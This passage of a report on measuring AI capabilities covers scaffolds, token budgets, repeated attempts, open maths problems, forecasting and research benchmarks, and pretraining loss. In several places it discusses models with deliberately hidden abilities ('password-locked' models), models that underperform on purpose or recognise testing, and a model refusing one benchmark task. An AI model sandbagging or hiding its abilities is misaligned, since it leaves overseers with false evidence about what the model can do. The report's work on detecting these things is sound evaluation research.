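Even so, most of the techniques seemed to improve performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning a model to use them usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. People who could not afford to train a leading model could therefore make an existing one considerably more capable.

Developers have since built some of these techniques into their models. Step-by-step reasoning was once an elicitation technique, but reasoning models now do it by default, so testers have to look to other techniques for further gains.

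### Scaffolds for recent models

Sceptics of METR's time horizons suspected that its simple scaffolds were holding models back. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these scaffolds with the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. One of METR's scaffolds, ReAct, is a loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. The other, Triframe, has copies of the model suggest and rate several actions, then carries out the highest-rated one.

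The developers' tools did no better overall. When METR recalculated the time horizons on random draws of its tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the draws, and GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

One likely reason is that developers built these tools for users who check in on the work, while METR's tests run with no user present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering more help, as if a user were there to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it instead of trying another approach.

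This is good evidence that METR had not missed a large, easy gain for these two models. It does not show that scaffolds are unimportant, because METR compared good scaffolds with one another. METR's preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so testing both models with only one of these scaffolds could misstate the gap between them.

A model does not always score best at its highest reasoning setting, so testers who use only that setting may underestimate it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 originally listed Fable 5's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a small business, under "max effort". Two days later, Anthropic corrected this to "high effort", a lower setting.

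### What repeated attempts can add

Another way to raise a score is to let the model try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A model that nearly always fails can therefore be very useful to someone who can make 50 such attempts, provided someone can recognise the right answer.

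Attempts are not independent when the same obstacle defeats every one. Suppose two models each succeed on 5% of their attempts across 100 tasks. One has a 5% chance on every task, so after 50 attempts at each, it will have solved about 92 of them. The other has a 50% chance on ten tasks and no chance on the rest, so it will solve only those ten. Real models fall between these extremes. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. Putting a model's average success rate into the formula can greatly exaggerate what repetition would achieve, so testers need to estimate the chance for each task separately.

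Recognising the right answer is easy when a computer can check a proof or run a program. Someone who can't tell the answers apart and picks one of the 50 at random is back to a 5% chance of success.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much feedback helps. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), let six models submit answers repeatedly. In half the runs, the models received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, resubmission raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. On FrontierMath the gains were 7.5 and 5.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

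Even the runs without feedback counted as successes if any submission was right, so a real user would still have had to work out which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, because models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

Testers also have to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on one long attempt or several short ones. Splitting the budget across ten attempts raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Newer models generally benefited less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A test that allows only short attempts could therefore understate a new model's advantage.

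### Larger token budgets

Longer attempts need more tokens, which evaluators usually limit to control costs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with the security company Irregular in which recent models benefited from 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and its software condensed earlier work whenever the record grew too long for the model to read at once. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

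Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. In AISI's example, a model's success rate might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or a little over five percentage points per doubling. That overall gain could change a decision about releasing the model.

McFadyen and colleagues found that the benefit depends heavily on the kind of task:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
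|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench (work on a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The gains in software were small partly because the budgets were already large. Similarly, when METR raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 to 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon barely changed. That does not explain the HealthBench result, where the score hardly moved even with about 600 times the usual budget. Either extra computation does not help much with such questions, or this scaffold and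 grading method could not show the benefit.

Newer models usually gain more from a large budget, so testing with a small one can hide a jump in capability. In a hypothetical example, multiplying the budget by ten raises an old model's score from 20% to 25% and a new model's from 22% to 45%, widening the gap between them from 2 points to 20. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing every model over the same wide range of budgets and publishing the whole curve. Too small a budget also shortens a measured time horizon, as AISI points out, so the horizons of up to 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November are lower bounds too.

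McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models could solve tasks that older ones could not, and that on most benchmarks they more reliably solved the tasks they were capable of solving. They used fewer tokens on only four of the six benchmarks in this analysis. A test that measures only how efficiently models solve familiar tasks could therefore miss most of the improvement.

These tests are affordable for an outside overseer. With the limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks, the number in one of AISI's cybersecurity suites, would cost about $3,550. But the cost rises quickly if the overseer also tries several scaffolds, prompts and effort settings.

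### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

If prompts and larger budgets do not work, testers can fine-tune the model on the task. If the model then succeeds, they may not know whether the training revealed an ability or taught it. To avoid this problem, testers can deliberately hide an ability in a model and see which methods recover it.

Greenblatt and colleagues did this with models they call *password-locked*. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The four main tasks were writing code, solving math problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

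| What the testers had | What they recovered | Where the method fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Good demonstrations | Nearly all of the hidden ability on three tasks, and often most of it from a single demonstration | Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, and explanations of code errors never reached the hidden level |
| Good demonstrations from one subject | Usually as much as with demonstrations from every subject, even when each subject had its own password | Results varied on multiple-choice questions, and training on a subject outside the lock did little |
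| Demonstrations from a mediocre model | More than the mediocre model's own level | Often far less than the hidden level |
| Only a way to score answers | Most of the hidden ability on code and explanations of code errors | Much less on mathematics, where the locked model's answers were very poor |

A single demonstration cannot plausibly teach a model to program, so if a model can program after training on one, the training must have revealed an ability it already had. This argument weakens as testers use more examples.

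The method in the last row is reinforcement learning, which can reward a good answer only if the model produces one. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues generated 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in all. If a locked model gave a correct answer only once in 100,000 attempts and never improved, there would be a 73% chance that the run contained nothing to reward, and the ability would remain hidden even if the testers could recognise a correct answer perfectly.

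This matters most for the strongest models. If a model can do something no person can, nobody can write good demonstrations of it, so testers have to rely on reinforcement learning or on examples from weaker models. Greenblatt and colleagues saw the use of weaker examples as a problem in Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model to elicit dangerous abilities. A poor result after such training could reflect the quality of the demonstrations rather than the model's ability.

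### What hidden abilities can teach about real ones

If an elicitation method cannot recover an ability that researchers have hidden in a model, testers have little reason to trust it to find an unknown one. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because a hidden ability may be easier to find than one that nobody has noticed.

Hidden abilities in real models may be harder to elicit than those in this experiment. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the models to do well on the tasks before hiding the ability, which probably made it easier to recover. A simple password also controlled the ability, while a real ability may depend on context in complicated ways. And because the weak models had learned from the strong models' answers, even the locked models gave reinforcement learning something to reinforce, whereas a real model might never try the right approach.

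The timing of the lock also affects how easily a hidden ability can be recovered. In a simplified task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked throughout training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked only afterwards. They still unlocked with few demonstrations, which suggests that the main results were not just a side effect of adding the lock late.

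The experiments also cover only abilities that some prompt could have brought out. They provide little evidence about how much a model would gain from new tools or extensive further training. They also don't show which prompting methods work best, because Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to make the locks resistant to clever prompts. The narrower practical lesson is that testers who have good demonstrations should try fine-tuning before concluding that an ability is absent.

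### A sound procedure

Evaluators should search hard for a model's abilities without mistaking luck or cheating for ability. METR's staff first use a small *development set* of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix technical problems. They then run the model on a separate, larger *test set*, with six attempts at each task and about 1,000 runs in all.

Testers who try many methods on the same tasks will find one that does well by chance, so it matters that the tasks used to choose a method are separate from those used to measure its score. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, whichever of 20 prompts it is given. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 prompts will score about 59% on average. Retesting that prompt on new tasks would bring the estimate back to about 50%.

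Testers then need to look for failures that have nothing to do with ability. When comparing scaffolds, METR read the transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own scaffolds. The scoring software had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. METR also checks whether runs had enough tokens.

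Testers can also mistake a refusal for inability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among leading AI developers, advises testers to distinguish the two, vary the wording of their prompts, and use the same techniques for every model they compare. Developers can do this more easily because they can test a version of the model without its safeguards, while outsiders may have only the public version.

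Cheating, by contrast, makes a score too high. METR searches for it with language models and keyword lists, and several people then review the suspicious runs. Impressive results need this check too, because a false success would invalidate the lower bound that the test was meant to provide.

Finally, a developer needs a margin for improvements it has not found. Davidson and colleagues recommend applying protective measures before a model's measured abilities reach a dangerous level. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded only 10% of the time, and treated the danger threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks. The low pass mark makes sense for dangers where an attacker can keep trying. At a 10% success rate, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success.

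To help decide how wide the margin should be, a developer could retest last year's model with this year's methods and see how far the score rises above the original result. The margin should probably be wider than that rise, because newer models tend to gain more from large budgets, and Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefited more from new techniques.

A low score could also be badly misleading if a model recognises that it is being tested or underperforms on purpose. The Frontier Model Forum lists deliberate underperformance among the explanations testers should rule out. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely. It also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. Both checks depend on the developer's cooperation, and the review also assumes that the written reasoning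 reveals enough about how the model works.

### When to stop looking

Testers have to stop at some point, and however many prompts, tools and training methods they try, they can't prove that a model lacks an ability, because the next one might bring it out.

Evaluators can raise the token budget until the score levels off, but this may take more than 50 million tokens. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on AISI's suite of 71 cybersecurity tasks were still improving at that budget. A score that has levelled off can also understate what a model can do. On three of the five main benchmarks, at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, and only a few because it ran out of tokens. A different scaffold might have led the model to try something new.

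Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for someone who wants good value. It is less suitable for setting an upper bound on what the model can do, because an attacker may be willing to pay more.

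Even a long run of failures rules out surprisingly little. Suppose testers make k independent attempts at a task and all of them fail. At the usual 95% confidence, the highest success rate that fits this result satisfies

(1 − p)^k = 0.05

At that rate, somebody else who made k attempts with the same method would have a 95% chance of at least one success, however large k is. To be confident that this person's chance is below 5%, the testers would need about 58 times as many failed attempts as the person could make. Against an attacker who can make 100 attempts, that means about 5,800 failures on a single task, which would cost around $58,000 at AISI's average price. The result would cover only the methods that the testers used.

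Hidden abilities offer a way to measure how good the search is. A developer could have one team hide abilities in copies of a model and another team look for them. Suppose the second team finds 90% of them, and the developer initially thought there was a 30% chance that the real model had a certain dangerous ability. If the team looks for that ability and does not find it, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7) ≈ 4%

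If real abilities are harder to find and the team would detect only half of them, the chance falls only to 18%. The developer's estimate from this exercise therefore depends on how closely the hidden abilities resemble real ones.

How long a developer keeps searching for a model's capabilities should also depend on whether it can reverse the release. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can keep testing it after release, watch how people use it, and restrict it if someone discovers a dangerous technique. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot take them back, and anyone with the skill and hardware can continue the search. Releasing the weights therefore calls for a more thorough search beforehand and a wider safety margin.

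## Unsolved problems, contests and other tasks without a fixed top score

Testers learn little more about a model once it has solved every task they have, however hard they push it. Some tasks avoid this problem because they have no fixed top score. A long list of unsolved mathematical problems can still distinguish between models that all pass every exam. A contest can keep getting harder because the opponents can improve too. An optimisation task, such as training a small language model to make as few errors as possible, nearly always leaves room to improve on the best result so far.

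### Problems that nobody had solved

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, produced by a model it had not released. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. It therefore solved about 6% of the problems it was given and made some progress on about 9%.

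A test with a low success rate can be informative. If all 4,000 problems were equally hard, then under basic IRT with a = 1 they would provide as much information about ability as 1,350 tasks perfectly matched to the model's ability. An analyst would need about a million requests that were 8 units too easy for the model to learn as much. A model with one more unit of ability would make progress on about 870 of the problems instead of 372, which would be easy to detect.

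djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, looked at mathematics as a whole. The analysis ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Ranking by mentions means that no developer chose the problems to suit its model. But mentions measure fame more than difficulty, and famous problems probably attract the most attempts.

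ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems differently, by having language models compare pairs of them by importance. Leech and colleagues find that OpenAI's October papers address 90 of these 500 problems with proofs, so the wave of results does not depend on one way of choosing problems.

djbinder found no evidence that AI mostly produces counterexamples, which can come from a long search without much insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

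### A proof from a model the public could not use

One of the October results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that they all have real part 1/2. Until October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver of the strip. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip.

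The number of primes below x therefore differs from the standard prediction by at most roughly x^(7/8). When x is 10^24, that allows an error of about 10^21, while the Riemann hypothesis would allow only about 10^12. The new bound is much weaker than the hypothesis, but specialists had not expected anything like it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens recalls thinking such a result was "complete science fiction".

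Daily use could not have revealed this ability, because the public did not have the model. Access might not have helped much either. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results, so few people would have had a reason to ask for them.

Outsiders can still check the proof, because OpenAI supplied a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the zeta function's definition from Lean's standard library, which leaves little room for proving something easier by mistake. An overseer that has never had access to the model can therefore confirm a lower bound on its ability.

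The proof is weaker evidence of how easily the model could do it again. A typical October result took about three hours of computation, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for the zeta function result, so that one may have cost far more.

It was also useful as a test for less than seven weeks. According to djbinder, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis itself on 20 November while working with internal Claude models.

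### Better models or more attempts

Once somebody publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training. Testers can still give the problem to models whose training ended before the solution appeared, as long as they keep those models off the internet. It is simpler to give old and new models the same unsolved problems at the same time.

In February 2026, Epoch AI added a set of open problems to FrontierMath. Dahlgren (2026) reports in *AI for mathematics* that by late March researchers had obtained solutions to one of them, about generalised networks called hypergraphs, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. These solutions put a lower bound on each model's ability but could not show which model was strongest. A writer for the site Understanding AI put the total at 3 of 50 problems solved around the start of August, before the autumn's results.

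The First Proof project poses research problems to several AI systems and has mathematicians grade the answers. Johnson's Washington Post article, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, described a round in which 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to do the grading. Four AI systems together earned passing grades on seven of the ten problems. A batch that small can show only a very large gain. If the ten problems were a random sample of research problems, seven passes would fit a true success rate anywhere from 35% to 93%.

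Larger batches need more good problems, and the mathematician Tao (2026) warns that these are running short. Anyone can invent an open problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but most are too easy, impossibly hard, or of no interest. A tester may care less than a mathematician whether a problem is interesting, but still needs problems of the right difficulty.

The amount of human help also varies. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of its October results. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. The harder theorem is evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together, so the two results do not show which company's model is better.

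Developers often don't report the problems their models fail to solve. Around the start of August, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success. Solving ten of 20 problems would suggest a much stronger model than solving ten of 1,000. In September, Tao (2026) complained that AI companies' refusal to disclose negative results was making it harder to tell which problems AI could solve.

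The October total of about 4,000 is an improvement, but a success rate still depends on who picks the problems. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%, presumably for a different selection. Left to Solve, a public register of 57,410 open problems, has a "graveyard" page that lists every failed attempt and why it failed. If developers added their own failures to such a register, outsiders could calculate success rates.

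More solutions can also come from more attempts. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that submissions to the preprint site arXiv have doubled in some areas in under a year. According to the critical *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, Anthropic and OpenAI promised $2 million in AI credits for a mathematics hackathon at Caltech that began on 30 October. At $100 to $1,000 per attempt, that would pay for 2,000 to 20,000 attempts. A burst of solutions in November could therefore have happened even if no model had improved since October.

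Record-keeping can also inflate the count of solved problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some changed status only because someone had rediscovered or verified a solution that was years old.

None of this comes close to explaining djbinder's figures. Thirty-two famous problems in six months is 16 times the previous record rate, and people had been trying to solve many of them for decades. AI must have caused most of the increase. To separate the effect of better models from that of extra computation, a developer could run last year's model on the same problems with the same amount of computation.

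### Forecasting against professionals

The forecasting site Metaculus compares AI systems with people on questions about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot leak into the training data. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it had been 20 points.

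Metaculus normally scores such a match as

lead = 100 × ln(p / q)

where p is the probability that the professionals gave to what actually happened and q is the probability that the bots gave. On this scale, an average lead of 20 points means that the professionals typically gave the true outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did. A lead of 0.26 points means about 0.3% more. Few users of a chatbot keep score of its predictions, so most would not have noticed the bots catching up.

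Progress may look much slower from here, even if models keep improving just as fast. Suppose that, on the best information anyone could have, an event has a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70% and a professional says 65%. The perfect forecaster's expected lead is

100 × [0.7 × ln(0.70 / 0.65) + 0.3 × ln(0.30 / 0.35)] ≈ 0.56 points

On a single question, though, the perfect forecaster either gains 7 points or loses 15, depending on whether the event happens. The average lead would reach two standard errors only after about 1,400 independent questions like this one. With fewer, the scores would not reliably distinguish a perfect forecaster from a good one.

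A forecaster would have to say about 39% on such questions to trail the perfect forecaster by 20 points. The bots closed a gap of that size in about a year. They can build an equally large lead over the professionals only if the professionals' forecasts are also that poor, which seems unlikely. A tie with experts alone cannot show whether scores have reached a new ceiling because luck decides most of what remains, or whether both teams may still have plenty of room to improve.

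Winning a tournament doesn't settle it either. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won it. The systems must have been good to finish there, but luck plays a large part in which of many good forecasters comes first.

Better questions would help more than extra tournaments. If the professional in the example were wrong by ten percentage points instead of five, about 350 questions would be enough. Testers should therefore choose questions where careful research changes the forecast a lot, and give the same ones to successive models. They would still be testing a whole bot, including its search tools and instructions, so a gain might come from those rather than from the model.

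### Research tasks with room above the experts

Some tests of research judgement have a ceiling built into the scoring. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and scored their answers by agreement with experienced researchers. Those researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 scored 60%. A model with better judgement than the researchers could lose points whenever it disagreed with them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has a similar limitation, because it scores proposals by how closely they match what researchers later published.

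*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores models by the results of the experiments they choose. Its eight tasks are in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, and the best achievable score on each is far beyond what experts reach. The model being tested describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs it on a single H100 (a high-end AI chip) and reports the result. The model then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

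Because the coding agent is fixed, a model cannot gain an advantage by writing better code. This does not seem to hold models back, since Opus 4.8 got almost the same result when it did both jobs itself.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task with the same coding agent and the same limits, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. The main measure is

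compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed / chip time the model needed

for reaching the same score. If the expert needed all 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison was a demanding one, because it set the model's average over six runs per task against the best human attempt. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for the experts as well gave nearly the same figure.

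Progress has sped up by one measure but not by another. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. Newer models evidently reach a good result much sooner, but their best results have kept improving at the old pace. A developer short of chips would care more about the first trend, and an overseer worried about breakthroughs might care more about the second.

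The multiplier can also reach a ceiling, even though scores can rise well above the experts'. It depends on how soon a model matches the expert's best score, so later gains do not count. A model that beat the expert with its first experiment, after one hour, would get a multiplier of 40, and its successors could hardly improve on that. To reduce the problem, Jaffe and Sherburn compare recent models with Claude Opus 5.0 and then convert the result into human units.

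The tasks cover only part of research. None of the 540 final submissions from 18 models contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring method on four tasks, as often happens in real research, and the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant.

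TasteVal also assigns models research problems instead of asking them to choose their own. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured the effect of luck directly in a side experiment where models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments. The researchers repeated 24 of those experiments nine times each, with fresh random starting points, to see how much the scores varied by chance. Because of this variation, even a perfect forecaster would have had an error of at least 0.21 on their scale. A crude forecast that repeated the last score had an error of 0.61, and the best models had closed about half of the gap between the two. Metaculus can't measure how much forecasts could still improve in this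 way, because world events such as elections can't be rerun.

### What each design is good for

| | Open problems | Forecasting contests | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About three hours for a typical October result, plus checking | Months, until the events happen | At most five days per run |
| Cost | Very roughly $100 to $1,000 per attempt | Professionals' time for every new set of questions | $282 per run for Opus 5.5, plus $9,123 per expert attempt, paid once |
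| Repeatability | Only with older models once a solution is public | Needs new questions each time | Same tasks for every new model while they stay secret |
| What a failure proves | Very little, since the problem may be beyond anyone | That people forecast better, given enough questions | That the model missed a result a person reached under the same conditions |

Failed attempts add to the cost of solving open problems. OpenAI's model fully solved about one problem in 17, so if its failed attempts cost as much as its successes, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000. That is still cheap for a theorem, but a tester also has to pay people to check any proof not written in Lean.

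Testing a new model on all eight TasteVal tasks, with six runs of each, would cost about $13,500 at Opus 5.5's average cost. The 24 expert attempts cost roughly $219,000, but they can serve as the standard for many models. Such tasks can also be run before a release. When METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 for Anthropic, it had access for ten business days and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

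Research tasks are the best of the three for setting an upper bound. About 3,600 of OpenAI's problems produced no result, and nobody knows how many of them any solver could have settled. On TasteVal, a person has already reached the target with the same chip and coding agent, so a model that falls short has failed at something possible, though it might still succeed with more effort. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its multiplier rose 1.38-fold, but the confidence interval included no gain.

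Open problems are most useful when a developer keeps its model private. An overseer cannot run TasteVal on such a model, but can check its proofs in Lean. However, the developer decides which proofs to publish, and could hide a jump in capability by publishing none.

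## Training records, staff judgement and inside access

A developer can learn that its next model is stronger by following the model's progress during training, asking its own researchers what the model does for them, and measuring how fast their work is moving. Outsiders see this evidence only if the developer publishes it, gives them access, or is legally required to report it.

### A measure that needs no users

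Training begins with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text and code. *Pretraining loss*, also called log-perplexity, records how badly it predicts text that it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words, looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. Doing this for every token and averaging the results gives

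loss = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%. Its loss is (0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3 ≈ 1.03. Raising the easiest token from 90% to 99% lowers the loss by only 0.03, while raising the hardest from 10% to 20% lowers it by 0.23. Any long text contains tokens of every difficulty, so a stronger model can nearly always predict some of them better. Loss has a lower limit, though nobody knows where it is, because some tokens can't be predicted with certainty, such as a programmer's arbitrary name for a variable.

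A developer can calculate a model's loss during training, before the model can follow instructions and often months before any customer tries it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Outsiders can calculate the loss of models with downloadable weights, but developers of closed models rarely share the raw pretrained model.

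### OpenAI's figures and the proposed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published training loss figures of a kind that companies had almost always kept secret. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues for making loss a shared measure across developers, and gives OpenAI's own record as a first step. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics. At these losses, the typical (geometric average) probability given to the correct next token was 37%, 40% and 47% respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%.

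In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the later pace, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

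The record has some weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If the new method produced 5% fewer tokens from the same text, a model equally good at predicting that text would have a loss about 5% higher per token. That could have hidden a real improvement in 2024, but it would not explain the steep fall in 2026. A larger share of code in the training data might explain some of the fall, because OpenAI measures loss on code. Raschka lists the share of code as one possible source of gains.

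A loss figure also doesn't show which tasks a model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A regulator who knew in advance that a model would reach a loss of 0.76 would have expected a stronger model, but would have had no particular reason to expect new theorems.

### Gains that loss misses

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's loss curve. The curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Loss falls over time at both companies, but each measures it on its own data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

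oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists Kaplan's three drawbacks. Loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning, which developers apply after pretraining. A company can shift the figure by changing its training or the format of the test. And a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain capability.

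Kaplan supports the first point with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002, about one month of progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026. The index rose by 22 points, about 17 months of progress at the earlier pace of Anthropic's models. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss in the table but scored below both reasoning models. It did score higher than GPT-4o, the other model without reasoning training, as its loss would suggest.

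Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated in general how much progress in capability does not show up as lower loss. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a given loss rose 52% as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov considers uncertain, about half of recent progress would have happened even if loss had stopped falling.

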